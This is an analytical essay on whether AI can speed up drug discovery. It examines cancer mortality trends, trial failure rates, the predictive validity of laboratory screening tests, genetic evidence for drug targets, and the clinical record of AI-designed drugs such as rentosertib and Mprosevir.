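The decline stopped around 2010. Until then the FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs in a typical year, and Scannell reports that the number has roughly doubled since. Approvals vary a lot from year to year. Clarivate's *Record new drug approvals* counts 59 in 2018, and the FDA approved 37 in 2022 and 50 in 2024. But 34 of the 59 drugs in 2018 had a rare-disease designation, and the average new drug now has fewer potential patients. Scannell calls the recovery modest compared with the earlier fall.

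### What stayed flat and what did not

Javorsky writes that FDA approvals "have remained flat for decades". That was a fair description in 2010. The number of approvals is also a poor measure of cures, because a drug that cures hepatitis C and one that holds back a tumour for six weeks each count as one approval.

Deaths are a better measure, and she is more clearly wrong about them. She writes that the growth of knowledge "has not significantly moved the needle on cancer mortality", but the US cancer death rate fell by 34% between its peak in 1991 and 2023, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). If the rate had stayed at its peak, 4.8 million more people would have died of cancer.

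The 34% fall in the cancer death rate over 32 years averages about 1.3% a year, well below the 2% Amodei used, although the decline was faster in some recent years. At 1.3% a year, the death rate would fall by 73% over a century, short of the 95% he hopes for. New cases are rising for several common cancers, including breast, prostate and pancreatic cancer.

*Cancer mortality projections through 2026 among young adults* forecasts a falling death rate from all cancers combined among people aged 25 to 49 in each of the 15 large upper-middle and high-income countries it covers, although more people that age are getting cancer. Javorsky also writes that cancer is "increasingly killing young people", which fits colorectal cancer. The study forecasts that the death rate from that cancer will rise by about a quarter among young British adults and by less among young Americans.

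Her claims about survival in the deadliest cancers are better supported. The table gives US five-year relative survival, which compares patients' survival with that of other people of the same age. ScienceAlert quotes the latest figures for oesophageal and pancreatic cancer.

| Cancer | Mid-1970s | Mid-1990s | 2015 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 49% | 63% | 70% |
| Myeloma | 25% | 32% | 62% |
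| Lung | 12% | 15% | 28% |
| Oesophagus | 5% | 13% | 22% |
| Pancreas | 3% | 4% | 13% |

Javorsky remembers a survival rate of 20% for oesophageal cancer when her father was diagnosed, and 14 years later she found it almost unchanged, at a still dreadful 21.9%. Over a longer period, survival has improved even for oesophageal cancer. In pancreatic cancer it has tripled since the mid-1990s, though about seven in eight patients still die within five years.

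Earlier diagnosis alone can raise these survival rates, so more convincing evidence of progress comes from patients whose cancer had already spread to distant parts of the body when doctors found it. Their survival rate doubled from 17% in the mid-1990s to 35% for all cancers combined, and rose from 2% to 10% for lung cancer. Modern scans inflate these gains because they detect small distant tumours that doctors used to miss, which adds healthier patients to the group and raises its average survival. But this is unlikely to explain the fivefold rise in lung cancer survival.

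### What brought cancer deaths down

*Cancer statistics, 2026* credits the fall in deaths mainly to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. In 2024, Katrina Goddard of the US National Cancer Institute and her colleagues estimated that about 5.9 million deaths from breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate cancers were avoided between 1975 and 2020. They attributed 80% of these to prevention and screening. Less smoking alone accounted for more than half. Treatment accounted for the other 20%, although its share was about three-quarters for breast cancer. These estimates come from models and exclude blood cancers, for which drugs have achieved some of their best results. *Progress in site-specific cancer mortality in Canada over the last 70 years* also concludes that prevention and cheap screening tests had the largest effect.

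The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to 11% in 2021, according to AARP's *More Americans Are Surviving Cancer*. FOX 13 Seattle's *Cancer survival rates reach record high* reports that the death rate from lung cancer among men has dropped 62% since 1990. New drugs probably helped in the later years. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* found that the rate for men fell by 2.3% a year from 1999 to 2011, then by 4.4% a year as targeted drugs and immunotherapy came into wide use.

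Javorsky is wrong that cancer mortality has hardly moved, but a milder claim holds up quite well: the molecular biology of the past fifty years has saved fewer people from cancer than the decline in smoking. Even so, this history partly supports Amodei. British and American researchers established the link between smoking and lung cancer around 1950, largely by interviewing hospital patients. A few clever people made the discovery cheaply, as Amodei has in mind, but acting on it took half a century.

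### The 73-day claim

Javorsky's weakest figure is for the growth of medical knowledge. She writes that this knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and, "by some estimates", every 73 days by 2020. The usual source for the 73-day figure is a 2011 article on medical education by Peter Densen of the University of Iowa, who gave it as a projection, not a measurement.

The 73-day doubling time can't be right, either, because it would mean 32-fold growth in a year. PubMed, the main index of medical papers, grows by roughly 4% a year.

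Some kinds of data do grow very fast. *Managing risks in drug discovery* reports that the holdings of the European Bioinformatics Institute, which stores DNA sequences and similar records, were doubling about every 12 months. The biotech company Markov Bio says reading a human genome cost $5,000 or more in 2010 and close to $100 in 2022. But a doctor can't learn anything from a DNA sequence until someone connects it to a disease. Javorsky mixes up data, papers and understanding in her comparison, and only data has grown at close to the speed she describes.

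### Where candidates fail

About 75% of the money spent on drug development goes to drugs that never reach the market, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Estimates of the success rate centre on 10% but vary with the companies studied and the method used. Endpoints News reported 6% to 7% for 30 large and medium-sized companies between 2010 and 2017. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) found an average of about 14% by comparing the number of candidates entering Phase I with the number approved from 2006 to 2022.

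The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, published a widely used breakdown by phase for 2011 to 2020.

| Step | All drugs | Cancer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I to Phase II | 52% | 49% |
| Phase II to Phase III | 29% | 25% |
| Phase III to application for approval | 58% | 48% |
| Application to approval | 91% | 92% |
| Whole path, Phase I to approval | 7.9% | 5.3% |

The last row is the product of the four above it. Regulators reject few of the drugs that companies submit, though their requirements affect every earlier stage. The failure rate is highest in Phase II, which is usually the first good test of whether a drug helps patients. Cancer drugs fail more often than average in both Phase II and Phase III. One likely reason is that a drug can shrink tumours, and so pass Phase II, without helping patients live longer.

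Richard Harrison, an analyst, compiled the reasons companies gave for drug failures in Phase II and Phase III trials between 2013 and 2015. Of the drugs that failed, 52% didn't work well enough, 24% were unsafe, and most of the rest were dropped for strategic or commercial reasons. Efficacy and safety failures can overlap, because a drug may work only at a dose that patients can't tolerate.

Scannell and Bosley note that drug candidates are also more likely to fail in human trials than they were in the 1970s. *Innovation crisis in the pharmaceutical industry?* (Laermann-Nguyen and Backfisch, 2021), a survey of the evidence, found the same trend. This is odd, given how much chemists and biologists have learned since the 1970s.

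### A better test against a bigger search

Scannell and Bosley explain this with a model of how companies choose drug candidates. Before human trials, a company tests candidates on proteins, cells and animals and takes the best ones forward. A test's predictive validity is how closely its ranking of the candidates matches how they would rank in patients. The two rankings are identical if validity is perfect and unrelated if the test has none.

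In the simplest version, each candidate has two scores. Y is its result in the test, and R is how well it would do in patients. Both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them, ρ, measures predictive validity. The company takes forward candidates that score at least y, and a candidate truly works if its R is at least r. The company wants to know what share of its chosen candidates will work:

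P(R ≥ r, given that Y ≥ y)

The company can raise that share by screening more candidates and accepting only the most extreme scores, or by using a test with a higher ρ.

Suppose one candidate in 100 would work in patients. The middle column below applies the formula to a company that takes forward the top-scoring candidate in every 1,000. The last column shows how many candidates the company would have to screen for each one it takes forward, for about 35% of those taken forward to work.

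| Correlation between test and patients | Share that work, taking the top 1 in 1,000 | Candidates to screen for a share of about 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 10,000 |
| 0.6 | 35% | 1,000 |

Raising a test's correlation with patient outcomes from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as screening ten times as many candidates, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 helps as much as screening a hundred times as many. Scannell and Bosley point out that most people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 too small to notice, whereas a machine that screens ten times as many compounds gets funded. When the test is poor, screening more candidates mostly finds ones that do well on the test but not in patients.

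Adding more tests doesn't easily make up for poor ones. In another of their examples, one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good drug for every 14 candidates screened, while finding one with three tests at 0.6 takes 70 candidates. A second test can make the choice of candidates worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly predicts results in patients. An AI model trained to reproduce the results of a bad mouse experiment could have this effect.

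The model also suggests how validity could have fallen while science advanced, because good tests become unnecessary once they succeed. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked in people, those drugs became cheap generics, and companies had little further use for the models. Bad models can stay in use for decades because they never identify a drug that would make them unnecessary. Scannell gives the example of cancer, for which companies had around 1,500 compounds in human trials in 2018. They had chosen these compounds using cell and animal models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

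Older methods were slow but often had high validity because the evidence came from people. Dattani and Trefethen, who present the medical podcast *Hard Drugs*, describe how the Chinese scientist Tu Youyou found the malaria drug artemisinin. She searched more than 2,000 traditional recipes and tested the promising ones, so use by earlier generations of patients had already provided some of the screening. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors also tried new compounds on patients with a freedom that Scannell says would cause horror today. Researchers can't return to that practice, so they have to rely more on laboratory tests.

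This explanation is a hypothesis supported by good arithmetic. Nobody has measured the average validity of the industry's tests over time, and nobody could do so precisely, because it would mean giving large numbers of drug candidates to people, including those that looked bad. Real scores may not follow bell curves, though Scannell and Bosley often got similar results with other distributions. The calculation shows that productivity can fall even as screening rises enormously, but not that declining validity caused most of Eroom's law. The Beatles problem and higher spending could account for a good deal of it.

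### Evidence from human genes

Human genetics provides some of the best evidence that better information about patients improves a drug's odds of success. A person born with a less active version of a gene has, in effect, taken a mild drug against that gene's protein since birth. If such people get a disease less often, a drug that blocks the protein is more likely to work against it. Statins, for example, block the protein made by the HMGCR gene, and common variants of that gene slightly alter people's cholesterol levels.

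Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched 29,476 pairs of drug targets and diseases against 81,939 known links between genes and traits. Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from Phase I to the market. The advantage was largest in Phases II and III, which test whether drugs work. The size of the genetic effect made no detectable difference, perhaps because a drug can nearly switch off a protein even when a genetic variant changes its activity only slightly.

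Only 4.8% of the programmes in human trials had this genetic support. If 10% of all candidates succeed, a ratio of 2.6 implies a success rate of about 9% without genetic support and 24% with it. Companies could raise the overall success rate by half, as Narasimhan hopes, if they increased the share of genetically supported programmes to just under 40%. This assumes that the support causes the difference and that companies can find enough suitable targets.

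Both conditions are doubtful. Researchers discovered most of the genetic links after the drug programmes had begun, so companies had chosen the drugs in the study for other reasons. According to *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, the gain from choosing targets this way in advance remains unclear. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, checked an earlier version of the finding at the drug company AbbVie. They confirmed that genetic support more than doubles the chance of approval when the responsible gene is clear. The association also held in later trials for diseases caused by a single gene, but most common diseases involve many genes, each with a small influence.

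Linking a gene to a disease may also not lead to a drug for many years, if at all. Minikel and colleagues counted 217 genes that large population studies had linked to type 2 diabetes before 2020. Apart from genes that already had single-gene evidence, only one of them was the target of a marketed drug. When companies started from genetic evidence, an average of 13 years passed before the first human trial.

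The finding also holds for cancer, though the ratio is slightly smaller. Most cancer mutations arise in the tumour during a person's life, and targets with evidence from these mutations succeeded 2.3 times as often as those without. But companies have already tried many of the obvious targets. Some of these are kinases, a family of enzymes that includes EGFR and that chemists know how to block. Of 25 kinases that drive tumours when overactive and have genetic support, drugs against 19 had already reached human trials. The less explored targets include genes that protect against cancer but are missing or broken in the tumour, and a drug can't block a missing protein.

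Cheap DNA sequencing helped medicine mainly where it improved predictions about patients. Scannell credits genetics with part of the recovery since 2010, because it lets companies match a drug to the patients who share the fault it corrects. This matching works best in rare diseases and some cancer subtypes.

### Could better reasoning have predicted the failures?

When a drug fails for lack of efficacy, someone misunderstood the disease. Amodei could fairly cite this as evidence that intelligence limits progress, since a good enough biologist would in principle have known better. But it supports his view only if the biologist could have worked out the answer from existing evidence. If the answer required a measurement that nobody had made, the limit was missing data rather than intelligence.

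Some cases favour reasoning. In the 1990s researchers tested a drug called xanomeline against Alzheimer's disease. It did little for memory but seemed to reduce hallucinations. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, and the company shelved it. Dattani and Trefethen recount what happened next. Other researchers realised that the drug was acting on similar receptors in the brain and the gut, and paired it with a second drug, trospium, that blocks the receptors outside the brain. The FDA approved the combination for schizophrenia in 2024. The main clues had been available for years, and an AI that read every old trial report might have put them together much sooner. (It still took a human trial to produce the clue about hallucinations, which nobody was looking for.)

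The lung cancer mutation T790M is a more mixed case. In 2003 biochemists in Germany reasoned from a similar mutation in leukaemia that a change at this position in EGFR would make it resistant to the drugs then in use, and they confirmed this in the laboratory. Two years later doctors found the mutation in relapsing patients. The prediction was right, but researchers could learn how common the mutation was only from patient samples, and a company needs to know that before it spends years developing a drug against it.

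Optimists about AI sometimes agree with the sceptics on this point. Markov Bio blames slow medical progress on researchers who insist on tidy explanations, and argues that machine learning could control biological systems without people understanding them. Yet it says the main bottleneck is the capacity to run experiments on realistic stand-ins for the human body. This is close to Scannell and Bosley's view that the main constraint may be how fast researchers create valid models of disease. The arithmetic above suggests that even slightly better models would be very valuable. Amodei's powerful AI might help to invent them, but researchers would still have to compare them with what happens in patients.

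Part of that comparison could begin now. Scannell and Bosley recommend revisiting diseases that have some approved drugs and checking which laboratory tests would have picked those drugs. Much of this is reading and analysis, so more intelligence would speed it up considerably. They also suspect that experienced scientists often know which of their tests are poor but use them anyway, because the tests are fast, cheap or fashionable, and because managers find it easier to count compounds than to judge a test's validity. More intelligent scientists in the same jobs would still face these pressures.

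## What AI has changed in drug discovery, and where data run short

Drug discovery has already gained a lot of one kind of intelligence. Over the past decade, software has become far better than people at predicting the shapes of proteins and proposing molecules to fit them. More recently, general-purpose models have begun to read the literature, write analysis code and plan experiments. If intelligence were the main limit, more drugs should be working in patients by now. AI has made early laboratory work faster, but nobody has shown that the resulting drugs are more likely to help patients. However, most of the drugs tested so far came from older AI.

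### Why AlphaFold worked

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it can stick to. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take a doctoral student years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold matched laboratory accuracy for many proteins, and in July 2021 the company published predicted shapes for nearly every protein in the human body. A structural biologist who saw the new database concluded that everything he had been working on was "just … done", according to an August 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI.

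AlphaFold had unusually good data to learn from. Since 1971, biologists had been depositing protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, all in a standard format. The archive held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold. At a commonly quoted average of $100,000 each, they would cost about $17 billion to replace. The problem also had a precise answer, the position of each atom, and an established test. Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP had tried to predict structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published.

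Cancer biology lacks most of this. Transformer says there is "no Cancer Data Bank", which is a slight exaggeration. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US government project, recorded mutations and gene activity in tumours from about 11,000 patients with 33 kinds of cancer. But it mostly holds one sample per patient, taken before treatment, so researchers can learn much more about what tumours look like than about how they respond to drugs. The answer is also harder to define, because a given cancer might need a pill, an antibody, engineered immune cells or existing drugs in a different order. The only conclusive test of a treatment is whether patients do better.

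David Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, makes a similar point. His company uses AlphaFold, but in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) he guesses that predicting a protein's structure is "one maybe 1,000th" of the kind of problems in drug discovery. He expects progress to come from many more narrow models like AlphaFold, and someone would have to assemble good data for each one.

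Even within protein science, problems have looked solved before. Dattani and Trefethen quote the biologist Claus Wilke, who remembers papers from 2003 to 2009 that made protein docking and enzyme design seem solved. Researchers still work on both, and the available methods often do badly on the particular protein someone cares about. Wilke attributes this to people starting with the problems that had the most data and the best chance of success, such as those involving water-soluble proteins.

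### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

The most quoted figures come from a 2024 analysis by Madura Jayatunga of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and colleagues. They reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. Only a minority had results. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts, and the ranges below follow from them.

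| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Rate | 95% confidence range | Industry averages used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | 29% to 40% |

The Phase I result is probably more than luck, but the Phase II result could easily be chance, and reviewers disagree about whether it is even good. Some compare it with a historical average of about 40%, while the data company PitchBook uses 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. If the true chance of success were 29%, ten drugs would still produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

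Phase I mainly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests whether acting on its target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore concludes that AI improves the molecules but does not yet reduce the uncertainty about the biology. This would be expected if laboratory tests are poor predictors of how drugs will work in patients.

The Phase I figure may also reflect the choice of projects rather than any benefit from AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

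If the Phase I gain is real and nothing else changes, Phase I success would rise from the industry's 52% to 88%, and the overall success rate from 7.9% to about 13%, slightly above the 12% that Narasimhan hopes for. This estimate is generous, since some of the drugs that now fail in Phase I would presumably fail in Phase II instead. BCG's own analysis assumed ordinary success rates in Phase III, where AI-designed drugs had no track record, and ProMarket reports that the analysis found a positive but modest net effect.

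Newer figures show the same pattern. IQVIA (2026), a health-data company, found that AI-enabled programmes at smaller drug companies had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years and did better than comparable programmes without AI. It also found that development across the industry, from start to finish, now takes as long as at any time in the past decade. Any time AI is saving in the laboratory has not yet shortened the whole process.

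All of these numbers depend on what counts as "AI-discovered", which has no agreed definition. Jayatunga's group included new molecules, vaccines, old drugs that AI matched to new diseases, and compounds aimed at targets that AI suggested. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that companies apply the label unevenly and that many of the results come from the companies' own announcements.

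Several prominent candidates have failed. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, went no further than Phase I, although *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes its safety profile as favourable. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that a Recursion drug had little effect, that Exscientia stopped a programme after seeing a competitor's weak data, and that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, adds that a drug Verge Genomics identified with AI for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles, did not get past an early trial.

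But a drug with Phase II results by 2024 usually began in the laboratory several years earlier, so this record is a reasonable test of the design software of the late 2010s. Today's models are much more capable, but they will not have a comparable record until the 2030s because trials take so long.

### Rentosertib, from target to Phase III

Rentosertib is the best case to follow because AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, wanted a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. Half of untreated patients die within two to three years.

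*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company found it. Software called PandaOmics combined gene activity and other measurements from patients' tissue with maps of how proteins interact and the text of papers, trial records and grant applications, and then ranked possible targets. The team restricted the search to protein families that a small molecule could plausibly block and that were relatively new to the disease. The enzyme TNIK ranked first. Earlier research had linked TNIK to processes that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for this disease.

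Insilico had checked its method by training the software on data from before a certain date and seeing whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up later. This clever test measures how well the software predicts what the industry will find interesting. That is a slightly different skill from finding targets that lead to a drug that works, since most of the industry's targets don't.

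A second program, Chemistry42, proposed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK whose shape researchers already knew from crystals. The first molecules bound tightly but dissolved poorly, and liver extracts broke them down quickly. The team improved them and arrived at rentosertib about 18 months after starting the target search. Phase I trials followed, including one in 78 healthy volunteers. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that the first human testing was complete 30 months after the search began.

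The Phase IIa trial gave 54 patients one of three doses of rentosertib and 17 patients a placebo for 12 weeks. Its secondary measurements included forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Average forced vital capacity rose by 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) among the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6) in the placebo group.

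Those intervals overlap, and a rough calculation from them puts the difference between the groups at −10 ml to +250 ml. The drug may well work, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. Serious adverse events affected 7 of the 18 patients on that dose and 3 of the 17 on placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common adverse events that made patients stop treatment.

In July, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of a Phase III trial of rentosertib, its AI-designed drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. It treated the first patient on 9 September, according to its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*. The trial will compare rentosertib with placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. The lead investigator expects approval to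 take three to four years if things go well.

Insilico announced the candidate in early 2021, so the target search began around 2019. Approval in 2029 or 2030 would come 10 or 11 years after that, compared with Narasimhan's average of 12. AI seems to have saved years in the laboratory, but patients would get the drug only slightly sooner than usual.

### The first approval

People's Daily's *China aprueba la comercialización del primer fármaco innovador asistido por IA* (2026) reported in September that China's regulator had conditionally approved Mprosevir, a drug for mild to moderate Covid-19 from Westlake University. It is the first new drug that Chinese researchers have brought to market with help from AI. In the United States, as of October, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The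 closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, with a decision expected in early 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Its discoverer, Nimbus, used physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people also dispute whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug.

AI had a useful but narrow part in developing the coronavirus drug Mprosevir. The researchers targeted an enzyme that the virus needs to copy itself. It was already a popular target, with more than 100 projects worldwide by the end of 2025, according to 潮新闻's *西湖大学自主研发，国内首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026). They exposed the enzyme to 49 billion compounds, each tagged with a DNA barcode, and read the barcodes to identify the ones that stuck. This produced more than 100 promising compounds. Instead of making and testing them all, the team used an AI model to choose nine, which took days. Six of the nine strongly blocked the enzyme.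 Two more years of optimisation, also with AI, produced nothing better than the molecule the team had picked from that first batch.

The developers emphasise that going from discovery to the end of trials took three and a half years. But they formed the team in March 2020, so approval came more than six years after they started. Covid trials are also quick, because most patients recover within days or weeks. Huang Jing, one of the scientists behind the drug, thinks AI has made drug research noticeably cheaper and more efficient but has not yet transformed it as a whole, because developers often use it for only one early step (刘, 2026, *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*).

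### Agents doing biology

Design software works on a problem that someone sets, but newer systems, called agents, can plan and carry out a series of steps. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in science, gives Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin as examples. Each is a team of agents that propose ideas, criticise one another's work and revise it, under human supervision. In 2025 Robin suggested that ripasudil, a glaucoma drug sold in Japan, might treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and people then tested the idea on cells.

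In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

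If Mestre is right about the guidance, people worked out where to look and the agents searched there. That would still be valuable, but it is a different kind of intelligence from the one in Amodei's forecast. Even by Anthropic's account, the agents searched DNA that laboratories had already sequenced. As of early October nobody knew what the new system does, and finding out will take experiments. If the system proves useful within a year or two, far sooner than the original CRISPR did, that will be much better evidence for Amodei's forecast than the search was.

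Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested research judgement more directly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Epoch AI graded the results by hand against that standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

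Epoch's work is about AI, not biology, and 82% is a decent score. But much of a senior scientist's value comes from knowing which results matter and which ideas to drop. A laboratory that can run only a few of the thousands of experiments AI proposes needs that judgement more than it needs extra proposals.

### How much faster a research project could go

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify those limits. They divided a biomedical project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results. Only one, carrying out the experiment, is physical. They also collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications.

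The speed-ups fell into two groups, with many below threefold and others far larger. A chemistry robot made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, while another system completed computer-based research projects in about 8 hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks. From these, Hebenstreit and colleagues chose a factor of 2 for what AI could deliver at the time. For highly advanced future systems, they chose 25 for physical work and 100 for cognitive work.

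They applied these factors to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of experiments. Three of the experimental months go to biological processes that nobody can speed up, such as cell growth. The table shows how many months the project would take.

| | Experiments at today's speed | Experiments 2 times faster | Experiments 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
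| Thinking at today's speed | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Thinking 2 times faster | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

With every improvement in place, the project goes ten times faster and takes 3.6 months, 3 of which are spent waiting on biology. If AI made the thinking 100 times faster but laboratories stayed as they are, the project would go only three times faster. The speedup would be about the same, even with the best possible robots, if all 12 months of experiments were spent waiting for mice to age.

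The factor of 2 describes the AI of mid-2025, so it is probably too low by now. It was already a cautious estimate for the early stages of drug discovery, since Hebenstreit and colleagues put the usual time from discovery to a candidate at five to six years or more, compared with rentosertib's 18 months. The higher factors come from favourable cases, some of them reported by companies selling the equipment. Some also combine speed with throughput. One automated system did 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, about 40 times as many as a person could, partly by running 16 at once.

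More importantly, the estimate assumes that AI will do today's kind of research faster. It leaves out changes such as replacing animal experiments with simulations, because nobody can predict them well. Those changes are a large part of what Amodei expects.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to apply the future factors to projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. All seven who answered the question thought the factor for designing experiments was too high. Seven of the eight thought the same about generating hypotheses and about carrying out experiments. They found large speed-ups more believable for writing and publishing papers. One study in the review found peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb the new tools would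 be at least a moderate limit.

A panel of eight people is very small. Their doubts about experiments are easy to understand, and one pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. Their doubt about hypotheses makes more sense if it concerns quality rather than speed, since AI can already produce hypotheses far faster than anyone can test them.

Some people at the AI companies now see testing as the problem. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, expect the cost of generating another hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of testing it stays high. Unless laboratories change too, they write, automated ideas will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench".

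### Why biological data are scarce

Cancer researchers want to see how a tumour changes as it becomes resistant to a drug. But a laboratory normally has to break a cell open to find out which genes it is using, so it can't measure the same cell again. A biopsy provides some of the tumour's cells at one moment, and the next biopsy will contain different ones. Researchers can watch living cells in a dish, but a dish has no immune system, blood supply or other organs.

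There are also far more possible experiments than anyone could run. People have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes about 200 million pairs. Switching off every pair and examining 100 cells each time would take 20 billion cells, for one type of cell at one moment. In 2025, the biotech company Tahoe Therapeutics released one of the largest data sets on how cells respond to drugs, which covers about 100 million cells. These were cancer cells that laboratories keep growing in dishes, not cells taken directly from patients.

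Other measurements depend on how fast an animal ages. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, and some primates live for decades. Jacob Kimmel, head of the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there was no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan. A company can buy more mice and learn more from each experiment, but it still has to wait two years to see how long they live.

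Old records are of limited help. A Transformer writer who trained as a neuroscientist less than a decade ago learned to record surgical measurements in a paper notebook. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe says his field has "piles and piles of data", but he doesn't know whether anyone can clean them up. Published papers also tend to leave out failed experiments, which a model needs in order to learn what doesn't work.

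Even clean records mostly reveal correlations, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, and more computing won't remove that limit. Suppose doctors give the harshest chemotherapy to their fittest patients. Those patients may live longest even if the treatment does nothing for them. If nobody recorded how fit they were, an AI system can't reliably tell whether the treatment or their fitness explains their survival. To find out, someone has to treat similar patients differently and compare the results, which is one reason medicine needs data from human trials.

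Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals in the 2010s to recommend cancer treatments, shows what can go wrong when a system learns from the wrong data. In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site Stat reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one test case, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding badly, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. IBM had trained Watson on invented patients, 635 of them with lung cancer and 106 with ovarian cancer. A few doctors at one New York hospital chose the treatments for these patients, so Watson could learn what those doctors preferred but not which treatments worked best.

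Watson is poor evidence of what present systems can do. They are far more capable and would probably have caught the bleeding risk, since the drug's label warned about it. Watson was also meant to choose among existing treatments, not to discover new ones. But a better model trained on the same invented patients would only have imitated the same doctors more accurately. Any medical AI that learns from experts' opinions without knowing what happened to their patients still has this problem.

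Robots could relieve part of the shortage. They already handle repetitive work with liquids and cells very well, and Hebenstreit and colleagues describe one system that picks 2,000 bacterial colonies an hour. Kimmel says they still struggle with much other laboratory work because it involves constant small decisions based on faint signals. A researcher may have to hold a wriggling mouse pup, or feel that an electrode has gone into the wrong place. Scientists who have used automated laboratories remotely also found it hard to diagnose problems or change direction mid-project. According to Transformer, robots will probably need years or even decades to acquire the necessary dexterity. That is a guess, and robotics might advance faster if much better AI helped design and control the machines.

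### AI as the experimenter

Amodei accepts that data are scarce but argues that powerful AI would work as a biologist, choosing what to measure and inventing ways to measure it. A good biologist would work out which few hundred of the 200 million possible gene pairs were worth testing, and use each result to choose the next experiment.

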